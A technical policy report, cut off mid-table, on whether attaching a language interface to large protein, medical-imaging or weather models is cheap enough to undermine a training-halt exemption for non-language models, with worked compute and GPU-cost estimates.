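# The cost of adding a natural-language interface to scientific AI models, and what it means for exemptions based on output type

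## What is an output-modality exemption, and why does the cost of adding language matter?

An output-modality exemption is a rule that frees an AI model from limits on training because of the type of output it produces. In AI, "modality" means a type of data, such as text, sound, images or protein sequences. This report considers an exemption based on language, in which a government caps the training of large models that write and converse, but not that of equally large models that output protein structures, medical images or weather maps.

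Engineers can join a trained scientific model to a language model so that the combined system can answer questions in ordinary English. If this is cheap, a developer could train a very large model under the exemption and add language afterwards. Whether that would defeat the rule depends on how much the addition costs, what the combined system can do, and how the rule treats combining the models.

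### What a halt limits, and what its drafters want to keep

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which calculate their outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Training runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the output. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where one operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

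A cap on frontier training forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP. A halt is a cap low enough to stop developers from building models more capable than existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a halt. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than developers used for near-frontier models in mid-2025. The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also aims to prevent systems that could automate AI research,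 since those might reach superintelligence quickly and with little human help.

Scher and colleagues worry about what AI systems can do, and say they would prefer to limit training on that basis. But nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before it is trained, so they use compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training, as a proxy. They also reject waiting to test the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models, which requires far more intrusive policing.

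Other plans would restrict hardware. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three academics at the University of California, Berkeley describe a pause that would end production of chips that can train AI models but allow chips that can only run approved ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, asks for laws that would slow the frontier down but calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

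Amodei was a biologist before he worked on AI, and he thinks cures for major diseases are a large part of what would be lost in a pause. IFP, an American think tank, also lists novel cures among the things a slowdown could sacrifice. Most people who favour a halt care about these benefits too. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty includes medical diagnosis and scientific discovery among the narrow applications that its research restrictions would still permit. Another reason to want an exemption is that a FLOP count doesn't show what the compute is for. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute behind several harmful uses of small AI models with the compute behind ordinary work, such as protein structure prediction, and concludes that thresholds low enough to block the harmful uses would seriously disrupt the ordinary ones. The comparison concerns small models and misuse, not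 superintelligence, but the same problem applies to any cap that tightens as training methods improve.

Drafters therefore have a reason to exempt some science, and there are several ways to do it. The MIRI draft would let an international technical body authorise carve-outs for particular activities, such as medical technology. The Berkeley academics suggest "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where training-capable chips could run declared research. Under both arrangements, scientists would have to go through an official to get computing power. An output-modality exemption would remove that step by automatically placing any model that produces no language outside the cap. Neither proposal contains such a clause. The nearest existing rule is the European Union's, which uses output type to help decide which models carry legal duties but does not limit training. The exemption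 examined here combines a halt's cap on training with a test based on output type.

### Three scientific models and a language model

In this report, a "scientific model" is a neural network that is trained on non-language data and produces outputs of the same general kind.

ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) explains that ESM3 handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together. It works on tokens, the small units into which a model's data is cut, such as a word or part of a word in text, or a single amino acid in a protein sequence. The user supplies whatever is known about a protein and masks the rest, and the model predicts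 the masked parts. Its output is a string of amino acids or a set of three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms.

Qureshi and colleagues state that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage, though they also report that users can enter English keywords for the function of the protein they want. Their statement is still essentially right, because the keywords work as labels and users can't use them to ask ESM3 why a protein is unstable or what to try next.

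A medical-imaging encoder takes in a scan, such as a chest X-ray, as a grid of pixel brightnesses. It outputs an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that represents the image. Scans that show similar disease should get similar embeddings. Doctors cannot read an embedding, but a second, much smaller network can turn it into a prediction such as the probability of pneumonia, and a hospital can use it to search its archive for comparable cases.

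An AI weather model produces forecasts without using any words. Its input is the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at a given moment, at points on a grid that covers the globe at many heights. It predicts these values at the same points a few hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input, repeating the process until the forecast covers several days.

A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict and generate text, one token at a time. The training text covers nearly everything people write about, and a large model trained this way can answer questions, write programs and draft plans. Although their outputs differ, language models and the scientific models both turn their input into embeddings and compute with those. Qureshi and colleagues note that ESM3 breaks proteins into tokens much as a language model breaks up text. A retrofit adds language input,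 language output or both to an already trained scientific model. The combined system consists of the scientific model, the language model and whatever links them.

A model below the cap needs no exemption, so a model's size matters as well as its type. ESM3 exists in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest was trained on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but these numbers are inconsistent. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the stated figure. The stated figure looks more like the compute used to train the largest version. On the lower estimate, the smallest ESM3 would fall below even the level at which the MIRI draft begins monitoring. The exemption would matter for the largest scientific models, and for even larger ones that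 developers might build if the law allowed no other large-scale training.

### Why rule-writers look at output type

The EU's AI Act defines "general-purpose" models partly by their "significant generality" but gives no way of measuring it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains which models count. Because many developers must work out whether the rules apply to them, the Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check". It considered a precise list of the abilities that make a model general infeasible, because abilities and uses vary too much. It therefore chose two criteria that developers can check without testing the model. They are the amount of compute used in training and whether the model generates language, or images or video from text.

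Output type also suits a halt because an inspector can determine it from a model's design. A halt requires a decision before training starts, whereas capability tests require a finished model. If the last stage of a network outputs temperatures on a grid, an inspector can tell from the code and training data that it will not produce sentences, however long it is trained. The inspector could say very little about how capable a language model of the same size would become.

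A simple test based on output type would be of little use if output type were unrelated to danger. The Commission argues that they are related because models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." It gives a weather model trained with plenty of compute as one example of a model outside the rules. Such a model produces no language and, if it can only model the weather, its capabilities are narrow in practice as well as under the rules.

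The Commission treats language only as a sign of generality, and it allows exceptions in both directions. A system that only transcribes speech generates text but is still narrow, and a model that generates no language could, in exceptional cases, be general. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines repeats that the criterion is not an absolute rule. These exceptions weaken the reason for choosing the test, which was to avoid judging capability. An official who must look beyond the output type whenever a model might be an exception has to judge capability anyway, and a halt would require that judgement before the model exists.

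Qureshi and colleagues object to the language test on different grounds. ESM3 designs new proteins, predicts structures, annotates functions and performs other tasks with little retraining between them, and they argue that a test for human language misses this generality within biology. They consider whether "generate language" might cover strings of amino acids, but conclude from the Commission's references to communication and speech that it means human language only. They also judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, though they describe this rating as subjective and not backed by measurement, and acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools add little real-world risk. If they are right, the exemption would cover some models that are dangerous even without an added language interface. The argument about retrofits doesn't depend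 on that claim, because it applies even if a protein model or a weather model is harmless on its own.

### The argument in four premises

Put as strongly as possible, the case against the exemption runs:

1. The exemption allows developers to train very large models, because those models do not produce language.
2. Developers can add language later at small cost.
3. The resulting system has the abilities that the halt was meant to prevent.
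4. The rule does not restrict the addition.

If all four hold, the exemption is hollow. A developer could reach in two lawful steps what the halt forbids in one.

Premise 1 mostly restates the rule, assuming some scientific models are large enough to need the exemption. Premise 4 depends on how the rule is drafted, specifically whether it treats the retrofit as training in its own right and whether it requires adding up the compute of the parts when they become one system. Legislators can change whether premise 4 holds by rewording the rule, but they can't do this for the other two premises.

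Premise 2 is that the cost of adding language is small, which here means small relative to the compute cap. A retrofit could be expensive for a university laboratory and still use a tiny fraction of the compute that a halt would allow. Developers also have to collect examples that pair the scientific data with text, such as scans with radiologists' reports, and build a working connection to a language model. A developer who downloads a trained language model pays nothing for its training, but if none were available, the retrofit would have to include that large expense. The cost therefore depends heavily on which developers are allowed to start with which models.

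Premise 3 is about capability, and people can easily assume it once they accept premise 2. Suppose a team connects a protein model to a small language model for a trivial sum, and the result writes accurate one-paragraph descriptions of proteins. That system is far from being able to automate AI research, let alone plan the destruction of humanity, so nothing a halt was meant to prevent has happened. Now suppose a developer trains a large scientific model further on trillions of tokens of text until it reasons and plans as well as a frontier language model. Premise 3 may well hold for that system, but premise 2 fails because the developer has paid for most of a frontier training run, which a cap on training is meant to prevent.

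In an awkward intermediate case, which is probably the most realistic, a developer joins an exempt scientific model to a strong language model that was already public before the halt began. The combined system costs little to build and can reason, write code and plan, but the language model could already do all of that on its own when the halt began. Premise 3 counts against the exemption only if the large exempt model contributes something to the dangerous abilities that the language model did not already have. Comparing the combined system with the same language model working alone would show whether it does.

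## How is a language interface attached to a trained scientific model?

Joining a scientific model to a language model can add two abilities. The first, language out, lets the system describe scientific data in words or answer questions about it. For example, a biologist supplies a protein and asks what it does, or a doctor supplies a chest X-ray and gets a draft report. The second, language in, lets a written request change what the scientific model produces, as when a biologist asks for an enzyme that stays stable at 70 °C and receives an amino-acid sequence. A system with both could propose the enzyme, explain the choice and revise the design if the biologist objects.

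To add language output, engineers can leave the scientific model unchanged and train only a connection to a language model. Adding language input often means retraining part of the scientific model, because its own output has to depend on the text. A weather model steered by text still outputs temperatures and winds, so a rule based only on whether a model produces language would treat it the same before and after language input was added.

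A system that only answers questions about proteins is easily mistaken for one that also generates them on request. *ProtChatGPT* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) connects three protein encoders to a language model so that users can upload a protein and ask about it. In one sample conversation, a user asks which amino-acid sequences a diphtheria antitoxin should contain, and the reply includes a five-amino-acid fragment, with a warning that it is only illustrative. The language model wrote that fragment as ordinary text, since ProtChatGPT uses its protein models only to read proteins.

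### Language out, step by step

Researchers working on images developed the standard designs between 2021 and 2023. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest one, used in LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about pictures. The same design works for proteins. Suppose a protein has 300 amino acids and the user asks, "What does this protein do?"

First, the frozen encoder turns the protein into embeddings, one for each of its 300 amino acids. If each embedding has 1,280 numbers, the result is a table Z with 1,280 rows and 300 columns.

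The language model replaces every token of text with a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. The protein embeddings are too short to take the place of these vectors, and they represent information in a different way. A projection layer therefore converts them:

H = WZ + b

W is a grid of 4,096 × 1,280 trained numbers, and b is a list of 4,096 more, added to every column. H has 4,096 rows and still has 300 columns. (LLaVA leaves out b, which makes almost no difference to the size.)

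The software then puts the 300 columns of H in front of the vectors for the question, and the language model processes everything as one sequence. The columns of H only have to affect the language model's calculations in a useful way, so they don't have to match any real word.

Training teaches the projection layer to produce such columns. Each training example has a protein, a question and a correct answer. At every position in the answer, the language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the correct ones:

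L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | H, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. The sum covers only the answer because the system doesn't need to predict the user's question. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each number in W and b were slightly different, and the training program adjusts those numbers to lower the loss. The encoder and the language model can stay frozen.

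Backpropagation has to pass through the whole language model to reach W. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) showed that this works even if the language model was trained only on text. They trained an image encoder to turn each picture into two vectors, which they placed in front of the text input of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They named the system Frozen because the language model's parameters never changed. After training on about three million captioned images, it correctly answered 29.5% of the questions on VQAv2, a standard test about photographs, although it had never trained on question answering.

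However, the researchers trained Frozen's image encoder from scratch, so Frozen was not a retrofit. A version trained with every picture blacked out still scored 26.2%, so the language model produced most of its correct answers from the question alone.

### How small the connection is

The projection layer in the protein example has about 5.2 million parameters, with 1,280 × 4,096 = 5,242,880 in the matrix and 4,096 in b.

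Many later systems use two layers with a simple non-linear function between them, without which the two layers would be mathematically equivalent to one. If the middle of the network is also 4,096 numbers wide, the second layer adds 4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 = 16,781,312 parameters, for a total of about 22 million. That is about 0.3% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter language model. At two bytes per parameter, the two layers would take up about 44 megabytes.

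LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, made this change, as *StableLLaVA* (2023) notes. Shu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models and Geometric Deep Models for Protein Representation*, tried it on proteins, measuring how closely projected protein embeddings matched projected embeddings of the proteins' descriptions. Two layers did clearly better than one, while a third added little and usually made the match worse. At least on that measure, making the connection bigger soon stops helping.

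### What the larger designs add

A plain projection layer gives the language model one vector for every embedding. This is manageable for a protein of 300 amino acids, but a global weather grid with points 1.4 degrees apart has 32,768 points at each height. Longer inputs take more compute to process, in training and every time someone uses the system.

A query transformer is a small network that reduces many embeddings to a fixed number of vectors. It contains a set of trained vectors called queries. For each query, the network computes a weighted sum of all the embeddings, an operation called cross-attention. It therefore outputs one vector per query, however large the input is. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 32 queries of 768 numbers each, while one of its image encoders produced 257 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. This reduces the data to about a tenth but risks losing a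 detail that a later question depends on.

Their query transformer has 188 million parameters, about 36 times as many as the single projection layer above, and they trained it on 129 million images. Training the largest version took less than nine days on 16 A100 graphics processors (GPUs). Wang and colleagues used the same design for proteins, also with 32 queries. When they removed the query transformer and used the protein embeddings directly, the system still worked, but a score for the accuracy of its descriptions fell from 0.321 to 0.287.

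Cross-attention can also go inside the language model. In Flamingo, a system from the AI company DeepMind, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) inserted new layers between the frozen layers of a language model. The new layers attend to 64 vectors that represent the image, so the text doesn't have to share its input sequence with image vectors. A gate multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α), where α is a trained number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers have no effect at first, and the combined system produces the same text as the original language model. Training then gradually increases the influence of the images. Without the gate, the overall score of a small Flamingo model fell by 4.2 points and training became less stable.

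Training these layers takes a lot of compute. The three Flamingo models have between 1.4 billion and 10.2 billion trainable parameters, according to a comparison by Li and colleagues. Developers can reduce the compute by adding fewer layers. In the small model, putting a new layer before every fourth original layer instead of every one cut the time per training step from 1.74 to 1.02 seconds and lowered performance by only 1.9 points.

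More parameters in the connection don't guarantee a better system. BLIP-2 has a smaller connection than the largest Flamingo, but it scored 65.0% on the VQAv2 test to Flamingo's 56.3% when neither was given worked examples with pictures. Flamingo scored higher, 50.6% to 45.9%, on a test that requires outside knowledge. Li and colleagues suspect this was because its language model had 70 billion parameters and theirs had 11 billion. If so, Flamingo's advantage came from the language model its developers started with rather than from the larger connection.

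Developers can also train the language model itself. In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves each original matrix M as it is and adds a correction:

M′ = M + BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. If M is 4,096 × 4,096 and the narrow side is 16, the correction has 131,072 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in M. Applying it to four such matrices in each of 32 layers would add about 17 million trainable parameters. *SVIT* (2023) trains LLaVA with either full fine-tuning or LoRA, and *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) uses LoRA with LLaVA-1.5's two-layer projection.

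| Method | Parameters trained | Vectors added to the language model's input |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer, 1,280 to 4,096 | 5.2 million | one per embedding |
| Two-layer network | 22 million | one per embedding |
| Query transformer, as in BLIP-2 | 188 million | 32 |
| Cross-attention layers, as in Flamingo | 1.4 to 10.2 billion | only a text tag; the new layers read 64 vectors |
| LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, as above | 17 million, plus the connection | depends on the connection |
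| Full fine-tuning of the same model | 7 billion, plus the connection | depends on the connection |

Training fewer parameters does not reduce computation proportionally. Even if only W changes, the hardware has to run the whole language model on every example and backpropagate through it. In Alayrac and colleagues' small system, a training step took 1.74 seconds with the language model frozen and 2.42 seconds with it unfrozen. Freezing it greatly reduced the number of parameters to update but cut the time per step by only a little over a quarter.

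Researchers disagree about whether training the language model helps. In Flamingo it lowered the overall score by 8 points, and in Frozen it reduced accuracy on VQAv2 from 29.5% to 24.0%. Alayrac and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it trains on new data. But fine-tuning the whole language model gave good results in LLaVA, and Wang and colleagues found that LoRA improved ProtChatGPT. The training data probably explains the difference. Frozen learned from short captions and Flamingo mostly from material scraped off the web, while LLaVA and ProtChatGPT used questions and answers, which are much closer to what a chat model should write.

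### Alignment, then instruction tuning

Developers usually train a language-out system in two stages. Alignment comes first and trains the connection to produce vectors the language model can use. Instruction tuning then trains the system to answer the question the user asked.

In the alignment stage, Liu and colleagues trained only W, using 595,000 images with captions. They paired each image with a request for a brief description and treated the caption as the correct answer. When they skipped this stage and trained directly on a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.8%.

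For instruction tuning, Liu and colleagues used 158,000 examples and trained both W and the language model. The examples included conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that needed several steps of reasoning. Collecting these from people would have been slow, so they had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write them. The version they used couldn't take images as input, so they gave it captions and the positions of the objects in each picture, and it wrote questions and answers as if it were looking at the picture.

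On 90 questions about 30 images, LLaVA scored 85.1% with instruction tuning and 21.5% without it. These percentages are not accuracy rates, because they compare LLaVA's answers with those GPT-4 gave from written descriptions of the images, and GPT-4 was also the judge. A system that has only learned to write captions tends to respond to any question with a caption.

BLIP-2 also trains in two stages. Its query transformer first learns from captioned images without a language model, then learns to supply vectors to a frozen one. Neither stage uses instructions written for images. On a test that Liu and colleagues designed, with 60 questions about 24 varied images, BLIP-2 scored 38.1% and LLaVA 67.3%.

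A protein model can be given a language interface in the same two stages. For ProtChatGPT, Wang and colleagues first trained a query transformer on 553,052 pairs of protein sequences and descriptions. For instruction tuning, they used software to turn research paper abstracts into ten questions and answers per protein. Leaving out these questions reduced the model's description score from 0.321 to 0.299. This loss isn't comparable to LLaVA's, which was far larger, because the reduced ProtChatGPT still trained on one description for each protein and its score measures agreement with a reference text.

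Instruction tuning doesn't always require changing the language model. The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that training LLaVA's projection layer alone was enough for chat demonstrations, though it took longer. Freezing the language model also preserves its existing abilities.

Recent systems have kept this basic design but replaced its parts. *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) describes existing image-language systems as generally having an encoder, a connection layer and a language model, trained by alignment and then instruction tuning. Its own model follows LLaVA's architecture, with a newer encoder, SigLIP, and a newer language model, Qwen2.5-7B. It tries to avoid needing instructions about images by training on captions and text-only instructions. If this also worked for scientific models, developers would need fewer specially written examples. *From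 Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents LLaVA as a minimal template and attributes most of its behaviour to instruction tuning rather than to its architecture's complexity.

### Putting text and data in one space

The low cost of LLaVA's alignment stage is a slightly misleading guide to what the same step would cost for scientific models. LLaVA's image encoder, CLIP, had already been trained on images paired with text, as had Flamingo's encoder. Before either encoder was connected to a language model, its embeddings were already organised partly around things people write about. A protein or weather model trained only on scientific data lacks this advantage.

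CLIP learned from text by contrastive training. This method uses two encoders, one for the data and one for text, and trains them so that a matching pair gets similar embeddings. For an image embedding u and a set of text embeddings tⱼ, of which t₊ is the correct one, a common form of the loss is:

L = −log [exp(s(u, t₊)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(u, tⱼ)/τ)]

The function s measures similarity, usually by the angle between two embeddings, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches. The loss is small when the correct text is much more similar to the image than the other texts are. After enough examples, text and images share one space, where the words "a dog on a beach" lie near photographs of dogs on beaches.

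A contrastively trained pair of encoders can search an archive by written description or choose the best label from a list, but it can't write sentences because it produces only a similarity score. It is an inexpensive but limited language interface. Contrastive training can also prepare an encoder for a fuller interface, as in BLIP-2, whose first stage combines a contrastive loss with two others.

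Shu and colleagues tested how well contrastive training works with models of protein structure. They froze four structure models and three language models, and trained projection layers between them. They scored each combination by subtracting the average absolute similarity of mismatched pairs from the average similarity of matching pairs, so a perfect score is 1. Before training, every combination scored close to zero. Afterwards the best one scored 0.39, but all the combinations that used the structure model GAT stayed slightly below zero.

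Whether a small connection works depends on the encoder, because a projection layer can't supply information that the encoder's embeddings lack. The two best structure models used detailed geometry, such as the angles between parts of the protein. The difference carried over to written descriptions. With the same 70-billion-parameter language model, descriptions scored 0.51 for overlap with reference descriptions when the encoder was the best structure model, and 0.13 when it was GAT.

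Contrastive training also has a problem with proteins that is less serious with photographs. It pushes apart every pair labelled as a mismatch, but databases often list the same protein under several identifiers, and distinct proteins can be close evolutionary relatives. Training then separates embeddings that should be similar. Shu and colleagues also found worse alignment for rare proteins than for well-studied ones, though they compared only ten of each. If that holds more widely, a language interface would be least reliable for the proteins that scientists know least about.

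### Language in

A generator trained without text has learned to produce plausible outputs x, sometimes based on partial information such as a fragment of a protein. To accept language as input, it must produce outputs that are likely given a text t, following the distribution p(x | t). Engineers call this conditioning the generator on text.

In the usual method, a text encoder, often a frozen language model, converts the request into embeddings. A projection layer changes their width to match the vectors inside the generator. Developers then either add the projected embeddings to the generator's input or insert cross-attention layers through which each part of the output can draw on the text. The cross-attention option reverses Flamingo's arrangement, in which a language model draws on images, and the same gate could let the generator start from its original behaviour.

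Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with weather models in *AGCD*. They had AI systems write a short description of the current state of the atmosphere from coloured maps. A frozen language model turned the description into embeddings, and a new decoder combined these with the weather model's own embeddings through cross-attention. This decoder replaced the part of the weather model that had produced the forecast, but the encoder's design stayed the same.

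To check that the forecasts depended on what the text said, Wu and colleagues also supplied descriptions of the wrong weather. For a standard measure of pressure patterns about five kilometres up, the typical error of a six-hour forecast was 131 units with no text system, 113 with the correct descriptions and 136 with mismatched ones. The content of the text clearly mattered. But the descriptions came from the same atmospheric data that the model already had, and no user asked for anything. The experiment shows that text can influence a weather model's output, which is less than showing that the model can follow instructions. (With a forecast, there would be little point in having it follow a user's wishes anyway. Language in is more useful for models that design things.)

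Conditioning can require changes to the scientific model because, in language in, the text has to change that model's output. The loss measures errors in the output, such as wrong amino acids or wrong temperatures, so backpropagation may have to pass through much of the scientific model to reach the new text layers, even if most of its parameters stay frozen. The computation this takes grows with the size of the model. In language out, developers can instead run the encoder once on each training example, store the embeddings and never train it. For a protein model with 98 billion parameters, like the largest ESM3, conditioning would be much more work than reading its embeddings. Developers also need access to the model's parameters and would have to check that the new training hadn't damaged its scientific accuracy.

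A developer can add a language interface without altering the scientific model. ESM3 already accepts keywords for a protein's function, so the developer could translate a request into those keywords, for example by tool calling, where a language model runs the scientific model as a program. Another option is to generate many candidates and use contrastively trained encoders to select the ones closest to the request. This method can only select from what the generator produces, so a demanding request might need a great many attempts.

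A system with both kinds of interface can use one language model and two connections. One carries the scientific model's embeddings to the language model, and the other carries the language model's embeddings to the generator. The developer pays for both, and the second needs its own training examples. Pairs of proteins and descriptions can be used to train either connection, but they are better suited to describing proteins than to generating them. The descriptions that Wang and colleagues used give a protein's name, function, family and location in the cell. A biologist designing an enzyme is more likely to ask for stability at a certain temperature, which those descriptions don't mention and which thousands of different sequences might provide.

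## How are the compute, data and engineering costs worked out?

Adding a language interface takes computing, paired examples and staff time. Research papers usually report computing in GPU-hours, the running time of a job multiplied by the number of graphics processors it uses. Some also report spending on data. Few report staff time, so any figure for it is an estimate.

### The compute formulas

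For a language model with N parameters and D tokens of training data, full training takes about

C = 6ND FLOP

*LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows where the six comes from. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices. To process one token, the model multiplies each matrix W by a vector x, which takes one multiplication and one addition for every number in W, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Backpropagation then does two more calculations of the same size. One finds how the loss would change if x were different, which is used to continue backpropagation into the previous layer. The other finds how the loss would change if W were different, which is used to adjust W. Together, the three calculations take 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

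A frozen language model doesn't need the calculation for W, so the cost falls to about

C = 4ND FLOP

The calculation for x has to stay, because backpropagation must still pass through every layer of the language model to reach the projection layer.

This is why training a tiny share of the parameters saves so little compute. The projection layer described earlier has 5.2 million parameters, 0.07% as many as an 8-billion-parameter language model. Freezing the language model cuts compute by only a third, because all 8 billion frozen parameters are still used in the forward and backward passes for every example. If compute depended only on the number of parameters being trained, the reduction would be about 1,500-fold. DeepMind's timings for the small Flamingo model roughly agree with the one-third figure.

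LoRA takes slightly more compute than 4ND because the small added matrices need training too. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction whose narrow side is 16, Thinking Machines Lab's formula gives 67.5% of the compute of full fine-tuning. The formulas leave out attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens in its input with one another. Attention can add noticeably to the compute needed for long inputs.

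Freezing saves much more memory than compute. In full fine-tuning, the hardware has to store every parameter, the calculated change for each one, and the training algorithm's running averages. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. The same model needs about 16 gigabytes when frozen, plus working space, so a small team can train the connection on a single GPU.

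### One run, priced

Suppose a developer has an 8-billion-parameter language model and one million examples of 300 tokens each. The 300 tokens include everything the language model processes, which means the vectors that represent the data as well as the question and the answer. D is therefore 3 × 10^8, and one pass through the examples costs:

- language model frozen: 4 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP
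- full fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision used for training. Real jobs fall well short of that, and *Uni-LaViRA* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, assumes 40% when it converts another team's GPU-hours into FLOP. At that rate the run takes 6.7 hours with the language model frozen and 10.1 hours with full fine-tuning. (Full fine-tuning needs more than one GPU for its memory, but the GPU-hours are the same.)

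The encoder also has to process each example, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token because it only runs forwards. An encoder with 650 million parameters reading proteins of 300 amino acids would add 3.9 × 10^17 FLOP, or 4%, to the compute for training the connection. A 98-billion-parameter encoder, the size of the largest ESM3, would need 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP, six times as much as training the connection. That is still only 41 GPU-hours, and the developer needs to run this step just once if the embeddings are stored. For a scientific model trained on 771 billion tokens, reading another 300 million takes about 0.013% of the original training compute.

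For language input, the scientific generator replaces the language model in the formula. Training new text layers through a frozen 98-billion-parameter generator, on the same number of tokens, would take up to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 83 GPU-hours.

GPU rental prices vary a good deal. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, cites market data that put the H100 at close to $3 an hour in August. At $4.50, one pass costs about $30 with the language model frozen and $45 with full fine-tuning. Running the proteins through the 98-billion-parameter encoder would cost about $190, and training the generator's text layers about $370.

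Actual training runs usually take longer than the formula predicts. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports training times for versions of LLaVA-1.5. Training the connection took 40 minutes on four H100s, and instruction tuning took 8.5 hours on eight, or 68 GPU-hours. The formula predicts only about 6 GPU-hours for instruction tuning with a 7-billion-parameter language model on LLaVA-1.5's standard set of 665,000 examples, assuming 300 tokens per example.

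Part of the gap comes from images, which can add hundreds of tokens to an example. But even at 1,000 tokens per example, the GPUs would have run at only about 12% of their maximum speed, so the $30 figure is close to a minimum.

Developers can easily underestimate the number of tokens per example. *Înțelegi Românește?* (2026), which adapts image-language models to Romanian, reports an average input of 186 tokens for alignment examples, 1,590 for captioning and 2,552 for reading documents. Text length can vary just as much. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that captions average 9.8 words in LLaVA's alignment data and 169 in a more detailed collection. Scientific inputs can be longer still if every point on a weather grid becomes a vector.

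### From one run to a finished system

A developer normally trains on the same examples several times, and each pass, called an epoch, uses as much compute as the first. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang et al., 2026) connected frozen DNA, RNA and protein models to small language models and varied the number of epochs from 1 to 32. With the smallest language model, accuracy on DNA questions peaked at 16 epochs for familiar biological pathways and at 4 for pathways absent from the training data. Eight epochs is a reasonable allowance, and it raises the frozen run from 7 to 54 GPU-hours.

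The developer must also choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Choosing them involves training several versions of the model and comparing them. The Romanian team limited this work by testing three learning rates and two warm-up settings on one dataset before starting its full runs. Published results can also narrow the search. In tests on 14 language models, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

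A project uses more compute than a single training run because some runs fail and others turn out to be dead ends. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), on robot-control models, reports using about 1,500 GPU-hours in total, including failed runs and experiments left out of the main text. That is 16 to 31 times as much as one of its main training runs, which took between 48 and 96 GPU-hours each. A project that retrained LLaVA-1.5 used about a month of GPU time, roughly ten times the amount needed to build one version of the model. Both projects compared many designs for research. A developer using a known method might need fewer runs, but one building a product that doctors can rely on might need more.

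In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This takes far more compute per example because the model has to generate every answer one token at a time. Fesser and colleagues had the model write eight answers of up to 800 tokens each to their DNA questions. *Vision-Zero* (2025) cites an earlier project in which 35,000 training samples took 167.4 hours on A100s, the generation of GPU before the H100. That is 17 seconds per sample, or about 5 on an H100, which is roughly 200 times as long as an example takes in the calculation above.

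Reinforcement learning adds expense but can improve accuracy. On questions about a disease that was absent from training, Fesser and colleagues' larger RNA system reached at most 62.7% accuracy with supervised training and 74.5% after reinforcement learning. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours for one reinforcement-learning run on image-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The runs used H200 GPUs, which Nebius now rents at $5.40 an hour, so 288 GPU-hours would cost about $1,600.

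Testing can use more compute than training. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), each LoRA training run took two or three GPU-hours, while evaluating seven models on seven sets of questions in five formats took about 1,000 GPU-hours. The table combines these figures for a project with an 8-billion-parameter language model.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost | Basis |
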